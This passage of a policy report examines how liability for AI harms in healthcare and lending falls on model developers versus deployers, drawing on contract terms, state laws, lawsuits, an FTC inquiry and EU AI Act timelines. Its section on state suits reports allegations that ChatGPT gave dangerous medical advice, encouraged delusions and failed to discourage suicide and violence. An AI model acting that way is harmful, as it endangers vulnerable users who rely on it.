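State rules also tend to apply to the organisation that deals with the patient. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. In banking, the lender must give a rejected applicant the real reasons, whoever made the model.

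Contracts can leave even more of the cost with the deployer. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringes someone's intellectual property, but this indemnity doesn't cover a patient's injury. Customers in turn protect Anthropic against claims over their data or over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

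Suppose the hospital supplier pays Anthropic $1 million a year and a court orders the supplier to pay the patient $5 million. The indemnity doesn't apply. Even if the supplier could show that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could normally recover no more than $1 million, so the supplier or its insurer would have to pay the other $4 million. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and Anthropic can revise the standard ones.

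The limit binds only the two companies, so the patient could still sue Anthropic. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component, the language model behind the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case never established whether a developer must pay when another company's product fails.

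### What the state suits and the FTC could add

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

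These suits concern a chat app that OpenAI both develops and sells, so the states don't have to divide blame between a developer and a deployer. If the states won, the effect on hospitals would depend on the remedy. OpenAI could satisfy an order about age checks or warnings by changing only the app. An order about how the model answers medical questions might lead OpenAI to change post-training, and hospital suppliers would receive that change in a later version of the model.

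The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. The agency has sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

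The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deception case would hold a developer to its own safety claims, which could make system cards more reliable but could also lead developers to promise less. The FTC's power over unfair practices could do more, because it covers serious harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, whatever the developer promised. Neither power sets a standard in advance for how often a model may give a wrong dose.

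### Where the floors are and whose timetable they follow

| Rules | Who has to act or pay | Which cycle they follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developer | Release cycle, since they apply to each new model |
| EU duties for high-risk products | Mainly the supplier, with some help from the developer | Validation cycle, from August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU product liability | Supplier, and the developer if its model is defective | Neither, since claims can come years later |
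| US sector rules | Supplier, hospital or bank | Mostly the validation cycle |
| US state suits and FTC inquiry | Developer, mainly for its own chat app | Neither, since courts and investigators set the pace |

The EU's start dates have depended on how quickly committees write the technical standards. The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the July amendments mostly delayed it without fixing it. The delay gives hospital suppliers longer to prepare, but at its 2026 pace Anthropic would release about ten more versions of Opus before August 2028.

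By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, a step due in August 2025. The Commission can already fine a developer, but the national authorities that will supervise many of those deploying its model are still getting organised.

There is a good argument for giving legal duties to both AI developers and the organisations that use their models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the organisations know the setting but may not know the weaknesses. The paper would keep the regulated organisation, such as a bank, primarily responsible and give others duties that match what they know and control. Microsoft helped fund the research.

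The EU is moving towards this arrangement, while the US rules for medical advice mostly set minimum safety standards for deployers, a kind of rule that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game. Safety in that game is measured on a single scale, so a minimum standard for the developer directly improves the final product. The EU's standard for developers, however, mainly covers large-scale dangers. A developer could meet it with a model that guesses doses as often as before, and the hospital supplier would still have to catch the errors.
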